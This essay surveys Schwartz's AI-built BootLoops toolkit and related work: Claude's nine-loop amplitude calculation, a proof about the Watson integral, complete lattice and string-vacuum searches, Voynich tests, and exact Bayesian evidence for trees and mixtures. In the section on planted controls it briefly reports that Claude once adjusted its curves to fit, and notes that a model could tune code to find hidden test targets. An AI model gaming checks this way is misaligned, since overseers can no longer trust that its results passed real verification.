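Lance Dixon of the SLAC laboratory and Stanford has led much of the human work on this amplitude. *仅用数天时间，大模型Claude完成散射振幅九圈计算* (张, 2026) reports that Dixon's team went from three loops in 2011 to eight in 2023, while most calculations in the field stop at two or three. Dixon and Li (2026) explain in *Eight loop form factors, amplitudes and patterns in planar N=4 super-Yang-Mills theory* that the step to eight loops relied on a shortcut called antipodal duality. This duality relates the six-particle amplitude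 to a simpler quantity with three particles.

Anthropic's physicists gave Claude Fable 5.1 a single prompt in Claude Science and afterwards asked only for progress reports every few hours. The model ran for several days, using the bootstrap methods that Dixon and others developed. It did the calculation by two independent routes, and the results agreed on more than 100,000 nonzero coefficients. 张 puts the cost of each route at one to two thousand dollars. One part of the answer expands to 30 billion terms, according to 新智元's *Claude刷新物理学世界纪录！单挑基于杨振宁理论9圈难题* (2026).

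Schwartz's test would be impractical here, because nobody has a separate program that can evaluate a nine-loop amplitude to thirty digits. The two routes agree, which is strong evidence against an algebraic error, but the same model carried out both, so Dixon's independent verification is especially valuable. In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz reports no comparable outside check of his fifteen new integrals, although they are easier to check.

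In *It Got to My Field*, von Hippel (2026) is impressed by the result but does not think it revolutionary. Several papers had explained a clear method for solving the problem, and he had expected computing power to be the obstacle, but it wasn't. Another group obtained most of the result at about the same time with far less help from AI. At least 90 percent of the computing cost went on running the language model rather than on the calculation itself. He concludes that the result shows little about whether AI can make field-defining breakthroughs, but a lot about what a theorist with a spare $1,000 can now do.

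Anthropic paid von Hippel for his article on its site, and he has not seen the logs of the run. He trusts the account partly because the work relied on the abilities of a public model rather than an internal one, so other scientists will soon try similar problems and notice any exaggeration. He was less happy that Anthropic contacted Dixon only after solving the problem, because he had expected the company to talk to the researchers first.

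新智元 quotes Dixon as saying that most theoretical physicists he knows had long accepted that language models would change physics, but didn't know when it would happen to them. It happened to him on 1 September.

The nine-loop result supports Schwartz's advice about choosing problems more than his case for the toolkit. None of these accounts mentions BootLoops, so a strong model may be able to write the programs it needs as it goes when a good method has already been published.

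## Proofs and complete searches: the Watson integral, string theory and the Voynich manuscript

If a formula matches an integral to many digits, that is excellent evidence that the formula is correct. But numerical matching cannot show that no formula exists, because after a thousand candidates have failed, the next one might still succeed. Searching a list of possibilities has the same weakness unless the list is guaranteed to be complete. Schwartz therefore needs a proof to claim that no formula exists or that a search has covered every possibility.

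If valid, a proof settles the question for good, but a single bad step can invalidate it without any visible sign. A wrong formula is easier to catch because it usually fails at the next point where someone tests it.

### A walk on a cubic grid

A walker starts at one point on a grid that fills space like the corners of stacked cubes, and moves to a neighbouring point at every step. It moves along the three axes with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, which add up to 1, and is equally likely to go forwards or backwards. How often will it return to its starting point?

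After two steps, the walker is back only if the second step reversed the first. The probability of doing this along the first axis is $a \times a/2$, so the total probability over all three axes is $(a^2+b^2+c^2)/2$. This is 1/6 with equal rates and 7/36 with rates of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The probability of being back after four steps is 5/72 with equal rates and 49/576 with the unequal rates.

The anisotropic Watson integral packs all of these probabilities into one function. "Anisotropic" means that the three rates can differ. If $p_n$ is the probability that the walker is at its starting point after $n$ steps, then

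$$W(w) = \frac{p_0}{w} + \frac{p_1}{w^2} + \frac{p_2}{w^3} + \dots = \int_0^\pi\!\!\int_0^\pi\!\!\int_0^\pi \frac{1}{w - (a\cos\alpha + b\cos\beta + c\cos\gamma)}\,\frac{d\alpha}{\pi}\,\frac{d\beta}{\pi}\,\frac{d\gamma}{\pi}.$$

At $w = 1$ this is the average number of times the walker is at its starting point, counting the start. With equal rates it is about 1.516, and the chance of ever returning is $1 - 1/1.516$, or about 34 percent. The integral also has uses in physics. For example, *Two-particle bound states on a lattice* (2023) uses it to study pairs of particles that bind together in a crystal.

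*Lattice Green functions in all dimensions* (2010) traces the history of these integrals. Van Peype, a student of the physicist Hendrik Kramers, solved the one for a different lattice. In 1939 the mathematician G. N. Watson solved the harder problem of the cubic grid with equal rates. At $w = 1$ his answer is

$$W = \frac{12}{\pi^2}\left(18 + 12\sqrt2 - 10\sqrt3 - 7\sqrt6\right)K(z)^2, \qquad z = (2-\sqrt3)^2(\sqrt3-\sqrt2)^2,$$

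where $K$ is the complete elliptic integral that also appears in the sunrise diagram. When only two of the rates are equal, the answer is a product of two different complete elliptic integrals. According to Schwartz, every exact result before his project needed at least two equal rates, so it remained open for 87 years whether a similar formula exists for three different ones.

### Why there is no such formula

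The proof depends on counting derivatives. The order of a differential equation is the order of the highest derivative it contains. $K$ obeys an equation of order two, so its second derivative is a combination of $K$ and its first derivative.

If two functions $f$ and $g$ each obey an equation of order two, every derivative of their product is a combination of $fg$, $f'g$, $fg'$ and $f'g'$. The product and its first four derivatives are five combinations of these four quantities, so the product must obey an equation of order at most four. For a square, $f'g$ and $fg'$ are the same, which leaves three quantities and an equation of order three.

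The solved cases fit this count. *Differential algebra on lattice Green functions and Calabi-Yau operators (unabridged version)* (2013) describes the fourth-order equation that Delves and Joyce found for a grid with one unequal rate.

| Rates | Lowest order of an equation for $W$ | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3 | Square of a complete elliptic integral |
| Two equal | 4 | Product of two complete elliptic integrals |
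| All different | 5 | None of this kind |

The last row is the new result. The argument for it runs as follows:

1. The BootLoops program Annihilator used exact coefficients of the series for $W$ to find a candidate equation of order five.
2. A method called creative telescoping proved that $W$ really obeys this equation.
3. Annihilator then proved that $W$ obeys no equation of lower order. The fifth-order equation is irreducible for general rates, so it does not split into simpler equations.
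4. A product of two complete elliptic integrals would obey an equation of order four, so it cannot equal $W$.

A familiar proof that √2 is not a fraction has the same structure. √2 solves $x^2 - 2 = 0$, and $x^2 - 2$ does not factor over the fractions. If √2 were a fraction, it would also solve an equation of degree one with fractional coefficients, and $x^2 - 2$ would factor.

Counting alone leaves a loophole, because a formula may contain square roots, in a factor in front or inside $K$, which can put square roots in the coefficients of the fourth-order equation. Removing them can raise the order. Schwartz closes the loophole with the equation's differential Galois group, the linear transformations of its solutions that preserve every algebraic relation between them. For $W$ this is SO(5), the group of rotations in five dimensions, and allowing square roots in the coefficients does not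 shrink it. Functions built from second-order equations have groups assembled from much smaller pieces, which cannot be combined to give SO(5).

The theorem therefore excludes far more than the products that people had been looking for, but it does not exclude every formula. A formula could still use functions from higher-order equations, and Schwartz describes $W$ as a period of a K3 surface. Special rates can also be exceptions to the theorem. He reports one carefully constructed set for which $W$ has a formula in values of the gamma function.

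The same kind of group can also help people find formulas. *Lattice Green's function of the hyperkagome lattice* (2026) studies a more complicated crystal. There, an orthogonal group forces the solutions into a form that comes from a second-order equation, and the paper uses this to obtain an explicit formula.

### Creative telescoping

Step 2 is the easiest part of the proof for an outsider to check. The method is to look for a combination of the expression inside the integral and its derivatives in $w$ that equals the derivative, with respect to the angles, of something else. Integrating a derivative leaves only the values at the two ends, and if these cancel, the same combination of the integral and its derivatives must be zero.

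A walk on a line shows how this works. The integral is

$$I(w) = \frac{1}{\pi}\int_0^\pi F\,d\theta, \qquad F = \frac{1}{w-\cos\theta},$$

and the identity is

$$(w^2-1)\frac{\partial F}{\partial w} + wF = -\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\frac{\sin\theta}{w-\cos\theta}\right).$$

Both sides equal $(1 - w\cos\theta)/(w-\cos\theta)^2$, as a student can confirm in a few lines. Since $\sin\theta$ is zero at 0 and π, the right-hand side integrates to zero. This leaves $(w^2-1)I' + wI = 0$, whose solution here is $I = 1/\sqrt{w^2-1}$. It grows without limit as $w$ approaches 1, because a walker on a line returns infinitely often.

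Finding the expression in brackets may take a lot of work, but checking it requires only differentiation. For the cubic grid there are three angles and the expressions are much longer, so the checker would use a computer algebra program, but would not need BootLoops or a language model. This is an unusually good safeguard against an AI that makes things up, because the check does not depend on how the model found the identity.

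However, the safeguard covers only half of the theorem. The identity proves that $W$ obeys the fifth-order equation, but the impossibility result also requires that no lower-order equation exists and that the group is SO(5). Schwartz relies on Annihilator, which AI wrote, to rule out the lower orders. A mathematician could repeat this part with other software, but that takes more expertise than differentiating an expression.

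Schwartz's co-authors on the Watson integral are Noam Elkies, a number theorist at Harvard, and Thomas Grimm, a string theorist. Their expertise in the relevant mathematics makes a serious error much less likely. The BootLoops paper gives only an outline of the proof, and on 1 October 2026 Schwartz listed the full paper as still in preparation. I expect the theorem to hold because the orders 3, 4 and 5 form such a natural sequence, but other mathematicians need the complete equation and identity to check it properly.

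### How a search can prove that it missed nothing

Some questions have a finite number of cases, so a computer can check them all. Suppose doctors test a drug on 20 patients and will continue with it if at least eight improve. There are 1,048,576 possible sequences of results. If the drug is useless and each patient has a 20 percent chance of improving anyway, the probabilities of the sequences with eight or more improvements add up to 3.2 percent. Schwartz writes that the usual practice is to simulate a few thousand trials. That would give roughly the same figure, with some noise. He also uses an exhaustive search to find the boundaries between Medicare's star ratings.

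The number of sequences in this example is obvious. Mathematicians have relied on computers for less obvious cases since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map. The hard part is often knowing when the list is complete.

For lattices, Carl Ludwig Siegel found a way to know in 1935. A lattice is a regular grid of points in any number of dimensions. Mathematicians sort lattices into families called genera, whose members look alike in every test that uses only remainders, such as whether squared lengths are odd or even. Siegel's mass formula gives a weighted count of the lattices in a genus before anyone has listed them. Each lattice $L$ counts for one divided by its number of symmetries:

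$$\sum_{L} \frac{1}{|\mathrm{Aut}(L)|} = \text{mass of the genus}.$$

In sixteen dimensions, take the lattices with one point per unit of volume and only even squared lengths. The formula gives their mass as

$$\frac{691}{277{,}667{,}181{,}515{,}243{,}520{,}000}.$$

Two such lattices are known, and with the same denominator their weights are 286 and 405. These add up to 691, so there is no third. Someone who had found only the first would have a total of 286 and know the search was incomplete. Counting a lattice twice would make the total too high. Most searches have no check this good. When a second search algorithm exists, Schwartz also requires the two lists to agree.

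### Counting the vacua of string theory

Schwartz applies this idea to the Calabi–Yau shapes of string theory's extra dimensions. Each shape's size and form depend on adjustable quantities called moduli. If nothing holds a modulus in place, it produces a massless particle, and Graña (2022) explains in *The Tadpole Problem* that a realistic model should not have particles of this kind.

Physicists therefore add fluxes, fields that thread through the holes in the shape, a little like magnetic field lines through a ring. Each flux comes in whole units, so a choice of fluxes is a list of whole numbers, or a point in a lattice. With fluxes added, the energy depends on the moduli, and a flux vacuum is a shape at which this energy settles.

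Graña cites an estimate of $10^{272{,}000}$ vacua from a single geometry, far too many for any program to list. Physicists already search systematically in more limited settings. In *Deep observations of the Type IIB flux landscape*, Chauhan, Cicoli and colleagues (2025) devised an algorithm that constructs vacua in finite regions of the moduli. Schwartz also wants a guarantee that the search is complete. His program Terrier lists lattice points in exact arithmetic and uses Siegel's formula to show that none is missing.

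Such a guarantee matters most when a search finds nothing. One of Schwartz's example questions is whether any allowed flux holds every modulus in place. A partial search could find such a flux, but only a complete one can show that none exists. The question is open because the tadpole problem in Graña's title is the suspicion that fluxes strong enough to fix a large number of moduli would exceed the permitted total.

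Even with a complete list of fluxes, someone has to show that a vacuum exists for each one, and Grimm and van de Heisteeg (2025) explain in *Exact flux vacua, symmetries, and the structure of the landscape* that the energy contains infinitely many exponential corrections. To show that a vacuum exists, Schwartz uses the Krawczyk test, which he also uses in his model of atmospheric oxygen.

In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz doesn't say how many vacua Terrier found or whether any flux fixed all the moduli. He leaves both questions to a companion manuscript, *Exact methods for string flux vacua*, of which he is the only author. The paper therefore supports the claim that a complete search is possible, but gives no evidence that the search taught string theorists anything.

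### Planted controls

A proof that a search is complete applies only to the search the programmer intended, so it doesn't rule out a bug that makes the code skip some cases. This risk is greater with AI-written code that perhaps nobody has read in full.

Schwartz's remedy is the planted control, which he also uses when he fits coefficients. In a search, he hides artificial targets of the same kind and size as the real ones and checks that the program finds them. If a bug made the program skip a tenth of the cases at random, the program would find a single planted target 90 percent of the time, but would find all of fifty only about once in 200 attempts.

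A program with a bug that skips one case in a thousand would still find all fifty planted targets about 95 percent of the time, so a small gap can easily go unnoticed. Siegel's formula is a much stricter check where it applies, because one missing lattice makes the total wrong. Schwartz points out that planted controls also cannot test the argument behind the program. If the programmer misunderstood which cases are possible, the planted targets will probably share the same mistake.

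A person or a separate program should choose the planted targets after the code is finished. A model with access to their locations could adjust the code until it finds them, even unintentionally, much as Claude adjusted its curves in December.

### The Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript is a book of about 240 pages in an unknown script, with drawings of plants, people and astrological symbols. According to Ancient Herald's *Medieval Voynich manuscript pages bound out of order* (2026), it contains about 38,000 words, and carbon dating places the parchment in the early 1400s. The book dealer Wilfrid Voynich bought it in 1912, and it is now at Yale University.

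Researchers disagree about what the text is. Some look for a language or a cipher. In *How the Voynich Manuscript was created*, Timm (2014) argues that the text's many similarly spelled words reveal a method for generating it. In *Not Deciphering The Voynich Manuscript*, rba (2026) considers the text meaningless, an "elaborate, extended medieval doodle", but admits that the evidence would not meet modern standards for proving a fraud.

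Proposed readings of the Voynich manuscript are hard to refute because a decoder can adjust the rules whenever a word comes out as nonsense. Schwartz turns each reading into a probability model, fits it on some of the pages and tests it on the rest. For example, if a reader believed that every symbol stood for a Latin letter, the model would combine a table matching symbols to letters with the usual frequencies of Latin letter sequences. The reader could choose the table that best fit the first set of pages, but would then have to use it unchanged on the others. The withheld pages serve the same purpose as the new points at which Schwartz tests a Feynman integral.

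Small differences between models compound quickly. If one model gives each symbol on the withheld pages a probability 10 percent higher on average than its rival does, it gives a run of 1,000 symbols a probability about $10^{41}$ times higher. But this only shows which model predicts better. A model of a scribe who copies and alters earlier words might predict well even if the text had a meaning.

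A correct reading may fail on the withheld pages if the test is too weak, so planted controls are essential here too. One could disguise a real medieval herbal with the proposed cipher, cut it to the manuscript's length and check whether the test detects the hidden text. Schwartz counts a reading as excluded only if the test has first detected disguised text of the same kind.

Schwartz lists this study alongside exhaustive searches and proofs, which is rather generous. The Watson theorem rules out infinitely many formulas at once, whereas a statistical test can rule out only the readings that someone has written down as models, so a slightly different cipher needs a new test. In the BootLoops paper, Schwartz does not name any excluded reading or give a conclusion. He leaves both to the companion manuscript, *How the Voynich Manuscript was written*, which he also wrote alone, though his field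 is particle physics.

A discovery made after the release could affect the test. On 19 October 2026, Lisa Fagin Davis of the Medieval Academy of America and Colin Layfield of the University of Malta published evidence that the manuscript's pages are bound in the wrong order. According to Ancient Herald, they argue that the book began as loose folded sheets and that the binder could not read it. Lee (2026) writes in *No Wonder We Can't Read the Voynich Manuscript* that researchers will have to revisit any work that relies on the current page order.

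Davis and Layfield's result matters for any model in which a scribe copies earlier words, because it changes which words came earlier, though they were not responding to Schwartz. It also affects the choice of pages to withhold. A folded sheet has four pages, which may share a lot of vocabulary if a scribe wrote them together. If two were in the first set and two were withheld, the test would be easier than it looks. Withholding whole sheets would avoid this. A model that treats every page separately would hardly depend on page order.

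## Exact Bayesian evidence: from coin tosses to evolutionary trees

Testing a reading of the Voynich manuscript on withheld pages keeps a flexible model from being preferred just because it was tuned to the data. Bayesian statisticians guard against the same problem by averaging the probability of the data over every value a hypothesis's unknown parameters could have, giving more weight to values that seemed more plausible beforehand. This average is called the Bayesian evidence for the hypothesis, or its marginal likelihood. In his lecture slides *Model Selection*, the phylogeneticist Paul Lewis (2026) describes it as the average fit of the model to the data.

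The average is an integral, and in most real problems nobody knows a formula for it, so researchers estimate it by Monte Carlo. With BootLoops, Schwartz can calculate some of these integrals exactly.

### Eight heads in ten tosses

Schwartz introduces the idea with a coin that lands heads eight times in ten tosses. If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of ten results has probability 1/1024. If it lands heads with some unknown probability $x$, a sequence with eight heads has probability $x^8(1-x)^2$. Treating every $x$ from 0 to 1 as equally plausible gives the evidence

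$$Z_{\text{bias}} = \int_0^1 x^8(1-x)^2\,dx = \frac{8!\,2!}{11!} = \frac{1}{495}.$$

The ratio of the two, 1024/495 or about 2.1, is called the Bayes factor. The tosses are about twice as probable if the coin has an unknown bias as they are if it is fair.

The Bayes factor multiplies whatever odds you held before the tosses, so it does not by itself mean that the coin is probably biased. If you thought a biased coin and a fair one equally likely, the probability that the coin is biased is now about two thirds. If the coin came from a shop till, where you think one coin in a thousand is biased, the probability is only about 0.2 percent. By a common convention, a factor below three is "not worth more than a bare mention".

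The averaging keeps the factor low. A coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time would make these tosses 6.9 times as probable as a fair coin would, but the hypothesis of an unknown bias also includes many values of $x$ that fit badly. Extra parameters therefore help a hypothesis only if the values that fit well outweigh those that fit badly.

The weights given to the different values of $x$ are called the prior. If you knew that a biased coin could only favour heads, so that $x$ lay between ½ and 1, the same calculation would give a Bayes factor of 1981/495, or about 4.0, which is above the conventional threshold. Both factors are exact and come from the same ten tosses. Lewis (2024) warned students in an earlier version of the lecture that the choice of prior can turn a good model bad.

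### Data counts in place of propagator powers

In the coin's integral, each possible outcome has a probability, $x$ or $1-x$, raised to the number of times it occurred. As Schwartz explains, other counted data lead to the same kind of integral if the model describes every outcome's probability by a polynomial in its unknown parameters. If outcome $k$ has probability $P_k(x)$ and occurred $u_k$ times, then with a uniform prior

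$$Z = \int_0^1\!\!\cdots\int_0^1 P_1(x)^{u_1}\,P_2(x)^{u_2}\cdots P_K(x)^{u_K}\;dx_1\cdots dx_d.$$

Physicists can also write a Feynman integral as a product of polynomials raised to powers. Apart from constant factors, one standard form is

$$I = \int_0^\infty\!\!\cdots\int_0^\infty G(x)^{-d/2}\;x_1^{a_1-1}\cdots x_N^{a_N-1}\;dx_1\cdots dx_N,$$

where $G$ is a polynomial that depends on the diagram and $d$ is the number of spacetime dimensions. The propagator power $a_j$ is the power to which the factor for internal line $j$ appears in the original integral. In the evidence integral, the data counts take the place of these powers.

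According to DeepTech深科技, Claude told Schwartz about the match. He had known only that such integrals were useful in cosmology and string theory. The connection was not entirely new, and he credits earlier work on it. Israel Gel'fand, Mikhail Kapranov and Andrei Zelevinsky studied the general class of integrals in 1990. Bernd Sturmfels and other algebraic statisticians later wrote statistical models in polynomial form, and in 2009 Sturmfels, Shaowei Lin and Zhiqiang Xu published exact evidence calculations for small models. Schwartz adds the programs physicists built for much larger integrals of this kind.

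Those programs rely on relations between integrals whose powers differ by whole numbers. The coin has a very simple relation of this kind, Laplace's rule of succession. After $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, with a uniform prior, the probability that the next toss is heads is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. To get the evidence for a whole sequence, you multiply these probabilities one toss at a time. For eight heads followed by two tails this is

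$$\left(\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac89\right)\cdot\frac1{10}\cdot\frac2{11} = \frac19\cdot\frac{2}{110} = \frac1{495},$$

the same answer as before without any integration. For evolutionary trees the relations are more complicated, and Schwartz finds them with Annihilator.

The shared form lets Schwartz reuse the programs, but a long DNA sequence is still harder to handle than a small diagram. Propagator powers are usually small numbers such as 1 or 2, while data counts can run into the thousands.

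### One site in the DNA of four apes

Biologists work out how species are related by lining up their DNA. Each position in the lined-up sequences is called a site, and each species has one of the four bases A, C, G and T there. For humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans there are three possible trees, because humans can be paired with any of the other three. These trees are unrooted, so they show which species group together but not where the oldest ancestor belongs.

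Each tree has five branches, one leading to each species and one in the middle joining the two pairs. The branch lengths are unknown, so the evidence for a tree is an average over the possible values of all five.

Biologists also need a model of how DNA changes. Schwartz uses the simplest, the Jukes–Cantor model, in which every base is equally likely to change into any other. For a branch of length $t$, measured in expected changes per site, let $x = e^{-4t/3}$. The two ends of the branch then have the same base with probability $\tfrac14 + \tfrac34x$, and the far end has one particular different base with probability $\tfrac14 - \tfrac14x$.

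A branch of zero length has $x = 1$, and nothing changes along it. On a very long branch, $x$ is close to 0, and all four bases are equally likely. Schwartz chooses an exponential prior with a mean of ¾ for the branch lengths, which makes every $x$ from 0 to 1 equally plausible, as in the coin example.

Now take a single site where humans and chimpanzees have A while gorillas and orangutans have C. Nobody knows which bases the ancestors at the two branching points had, so we add up all 16 combinations. Each is a product of five branch factors. With $x_1$ to $x_4$ for humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans in that order, and $x_5$ for the middle branch, the tree that pairs humans with chimpanzees gives this site a probability of

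$$f = \tfrac{1}{256}\bigl[1 + 3(x_1x_2+x_3x_4) + 9x_1x_2x_3x_4 - x_5(x_1+x_2)(x_3+x_4)$$
$$\qquad -\,2x_5(x_1x_2x_3+x_1x_2x_4+x_1x_3x_4+x_2x_3x_4) - 4x_1x_2x_3x_4x_5\bigr].$$

If every $x$ is 1, the bracket is zero, as it should be, because species cannot differ if no branch has any length. Replacing each $x$ by its average, ½, gives the evidence, 31/4096. The same calculation gives 11/4096 for the tree that pairs humans with gorillas and for the tree that pairs humans with orangutans.

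This one site therefore favours the human–chimpanzee tree over either alternative by a factor of 31/11, or about 2.8. If all three trees were equally plausible beforehand, the human–chimpanzee tree now has a probability of 31/53, or 58 percent.

The two losing trees have exactly the same evidence because gorillas and orangutans have the same base here. Swapping their names leaves the data unchanged but turns one tree into the other. Schwartz points out that an exact program returns the same fraction for both trees, whereas ordinary computer arithmetic gives two nearby numbers.

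With more sites, we multiply their polynomials together before averaging, because all the sites share the same branch lengths. Each term of the product is a fraction times powers of the $x$s, and the average of $x^m$ is $1/(m+1)$. The evidence is the sum of the terms' averages, so it is an exact fraction however long the DNA sequence is.

### Rebuilding a fraction from remainders

For a long sequence, the numerator and denominator of this fraction can be enormous, so adding up the terms directly would mean carrying huge numbers through every step. BootLoops works with remainders instead.

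For the human–chimpanzee tree, the average of the bracket is a sum of sixteenths:

$$\frac{16 + 24 + 9 - 8 - 8 - 2}{16} = \frac{31}{16}.$$

Suppose we know the denominator is 16 but want to find the numerator without handling large numbers. Dividing each number by 7 and keeping the remainders gives 2 + 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 3. Doing the same with 11 gives 5 + 2 + 9 − 8 − 8 − 2 = −2, which is equivalent to a remainder of 9. The only whole number from 0 to 76 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 9 when divided by 11 is 31.

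This is the Chinese remainder theorem. In a real calculation, the program never rounds, and it uses many primes, each small enough for the processor to handle in one step. It can work out a limit on the size of the denominator from the number of sites alone, and use that limit to determine how many primes are enough.

Schwartz has the program rebuild the fraction twice from different sets of primes, and the two results must agree. He also compares the fraction with a high-precision numerical integration. These checks test the arithmetic well, but a mistake in the polynomials could affect every version of the calculation.

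### Four species, five species and no further

In RevBayes' *Model Selection* (2015), a tutorial for a program that infers evolutionary trees, the developers told users that exact solutions for the evidence were not known for phylogenetic models. Schwartz now has them for trees of four and five species, but exact calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger trees:

| Species | Possible unrooted trees | Branches | Most terms the full product can have for 1,000 sites |
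|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 5 | About $10^{15}$ |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | About $10^{21}$ |
| 10 | 2,027,025 | 17 | About $10^{51}$ |

The last column counts every combination of powers that could occur, from 0 to 1,000 for each branch. Relations like Laplace's rule can let a program avoid writing out all these terms. But biologists often want trees with hundreds of species, and Schwartz acknowledges that the computation required still rises steeply as species are added.

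The model of DNA change also has to be simple. JaCK & Jill, the BootLoops program for this work, handles four species. It gives the evidence as an exact fraction for the Jukes–Cantor model and for Kimura's, which allows some kinds of change to happen more often than others. For more realistic models, such as those where some sites evolve faster than others, it uses ball arithmetic and returns a range guaranteed to contain the evidence. If the ranges for two trees overlap, the program reports that the comparison is inconclusive.

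### Whether sampling noise ever changed the answer

Schwartz, Scott Edwards and Paul Lewis wrote two companion manuscripts on evolutionary trees. Lewis is well placed to judge the method because he helped develop stepping-stone sampling, one of the Monte Carlo methods it would replace. Schwartz leaves the findings to these manuscripts. In the BootLoops paper, he names no species whose place in the tree changed after an exact calculation, and he gives no figures for how far off the Monte Carlo estimates were.

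Those are the most important results for biologists, because sampling noise matters only when two trees are nearly tied. Suppose a Monte Carlo program estimates the natural logarithm of each tree's evidence with a typical error of 0.5. The difference between two such estimates then has a typical error of about 0.7. The program will favour the wrong tree about 7 percent of the time if the true Bayes factor is 2.8, but almost never if it is 1,000.

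Even in the close case, a biologist may lose very little by using a noisy estimate. A factor of 2.8 is too weak to settle how species are related, and a careful researcher could see from the estimate's error bar that the data do not decide the matter.

A better argument for exact calculation is that the error bar itself may be wrong. Schwartz notes that a sampler can pass the usual tests while missing a whole region of parameter values that fit the data well. A researcher would then see a small error bar around a bad estimate. Monte Carlo methods also vary widely in accuracy, and the slower ones are not always better. Exact answers would show which methods can be trusted on small trees, and biologists could then use the best ones on larger trees with more confidence. This may be the most useful application of the exact method, even if no published tree changes.

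Another possible use is in methods that assemble a large tree from thousands of four-species trees. If a sampler's errors tend in the same direction, they could add up across these small trees. An exact program would remove this source of error if it were fast enough to run thousands of times.

The prior can easily matter more than the noise. A mean branch length of ¾ is far too long for apes, since human and chimpanzee DNA differ at just over 1% of sites. An exponential prior with a mean of 0.1 keeps the calculation exact and raises the average $x$ from ½ to 15/17. The Bayes factor from the single ape site then rises from 2.8 to about 16. On short branches, two species rarely arrive at the same base by coincidence, so a shared base is much stronger evidence that they belong together. With thousands of sites, the data largely determine the branch lengths and the prior usually matters less.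 But a biologist who reports an exact Bayes factor should say how much it changes under another reasonable prior.

The model can also be wrong. All these calculations assume that every site has the same tree, but different parts of the genome can have different histories. If the assumptions are badly wrong, adding sites can make a researcher increasingly certain of the wrong tree.

### One population or several

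Schwartz and the statistician Subhabrata Sen apply the same approach to mixture models, which describe data that may come from several populations. For example, a biologist who measures a group of insects may want to know whether they belong to one species or two.

Coins again provide a small example. Two people each toss a coin twice. One gets two heads and the other two tails. If both used the same coin, with an unknown bias, the evidence is

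$$\int_0^1 x^2(1-x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{30}.$$

Now suppose there were two coins with separate unknown biases, and each person picked one at random. Half the time they would have picked the same coin, which again gives a probability of 1/30. The other half of the time they would have picked different coins. One person's two heads and the other's two tails would then each have probability 1/3, giving a joint probability of 1/9. The evidence for two coins is the average of 1/30 and 1/9, or 13/180, which is 13/6 (about 2.2) times the evidence for one.

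With ten people there are 1,024 ways to assign the coins, and the number doubles with each extra person. Statisticians have treated the evidence for such models as intractable for decades. But when the measurements can take only a limited number of values, many assignments give the same result, and a program can group them. The BootLoops program Mixalot does the whole calculation as a finite sum, using the 2009 method of Lin, Sturmfels and Xu. The title of Schwartz and Sen's manuscript contains the phrase "from two components to infinity", so the manuscript evidently also covers models with no fixed limit on the number of populations.

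The main achievement Schwartz describes in the BootLoops paper is that the calculation is possible. As with the trees, he does not say there whether it changed the number of populations anyone had found in real data. That question may matter more here than for the trees, because the number of populations is often what the researcher wants to know, and neighbouring numbers can have very similar evidence.

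### Genes that switch on in bursts

Many genes are active only in short bursts. A cell makes several RNA copies of the gene, then none for a long time. Biologists can estimate how often the bursts happen and how large they are by counting the copies in individual cells. Schwartz worked on this problem with the computational biologist Martin Hemberg.

The likelihood of the counts is a product of hundreds of factors. Schwartz complains that standard programs give no limit on the rounding error that builds up in this product, so he and Hemberg calculate it in ball arithmetic.

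Multiplying 500 factors in sixteen-digit arithmetic loses about three digits at worst, so the multiplication itself is unlikely to cause much trouble. The greater danger is in calculating each factor, because the formulas can involve subtracting nearly equal numbers. Schwartz warns that one such subtraction can destroy thirty digits. A biologist who has seen a fitting program return absurd burst rates would have good reason to try the guaranteed version.

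For well-behaved genes, rounding error is probably minor compared with measurement error. Current methods miss many of the RNA molecules in a cell, so a count of three might mean the cell contained ten or twenty. To show that the guaranteed arithmetic matters in practice, Schwartz and Hemberg would need to find genes for which ordinary programs give noticeably different burst rates. The BootLoops paper contains no such comparison.

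### Shared authorship in the Federalist Papers, Shakespeare and the Bible

Schwartz was the sole author of another manuscript, on disputed authorship. Scholars have long identified authors by counting function words such as "the", "of" and "upon", which writers use unconsciously and at fairly steady rates. The Federalist Papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pen name in 1787 and 1788, are a classic case. Hamilton used "upon" far more often than Madison did, which helped statisticians assign the disputed essays to Madison.

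Most such studies assign each text to a single author. Schwartz treats a text as a possible mixture of two or more people's writing. Each proposed division among authors is a separate hypothesis, whose evidence he can calculate with an explicit formula. In principle this could show whether a second writer contributed to a Shakespeare play, and which scenes he wrote.

The BootLoops paper gives no verdict on any of the three works. Literary scholars will want to question the method's assumption that an author's words are independent draws at fixed rates, since the same person writes differently in a comic scene and in a funeral speech. The method could wrongly attribute such a change to a second author, with extremely high confidence, because small differences in word rates produce enormous Bayes factors over thousands of words. The Bible is even harder to analyze because generations of editors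 may have worked on the same passage.

The Federalist Papers are a good test for this problem because historians agree on who wrote most of the essays. Schwartz could run the program on essays that Hamilton certainly wrote alone and see how often it finds two authors. He could also splice together passages by Hamilton and Madison and check whether the program finds the joins. If it failed either test, it should not be used on Shakespeare, even if it calculates the evidence exactly.

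## Forests and human genomes: what experts changed

Schwartz also applied exact calculations to two large sets of field data: counts of trees in Panama and mutations in human DNA. Both times, a specialist admired the mathematics but doubted that the result mattered much, then suggested a better question and worked on it with him.

### A forest as a lottery

A tropical forest can contain hundreds of tree species that all need light, water and the same few nutrients. Ecologists have long wondered why the best competitors don't take over. The usual answer is that species differ, so each does best in some places or years. In 2001 the ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed ignoring these differences to see how much of a real forest's pattern would appear anyway.

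In his neutral theory, whenever a tree on a plot dies, another replaces it. With probability $m$, the new tree's seed comes from the surrounding region. Otherwise, its parent is a randomly chosen tree on the plot. A tree's species doesn't affect its chances of dying or reproducing. New species occasionally arise in the region, and a number called θ measures the region's diversity.

To test the theory, ecologists need to know how probable it makes the counts they observe. Rampal Etienne published a formula for this probability in 2005, and an example with three trees is enough to show how it works.

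Suppose first that the trees are a random sample from the whole region. After you have looked at $k$ trees, the next one belongs to a new species with probability $\theta/(\theta+k)$, and otherwise to the same species as a randomly chosen earlier tree. With θ = 1, the second tree matches the first with probability 1/2, and the third then matches both with probability 2/3. All three trees therefore belong to one species with probability 1/3.

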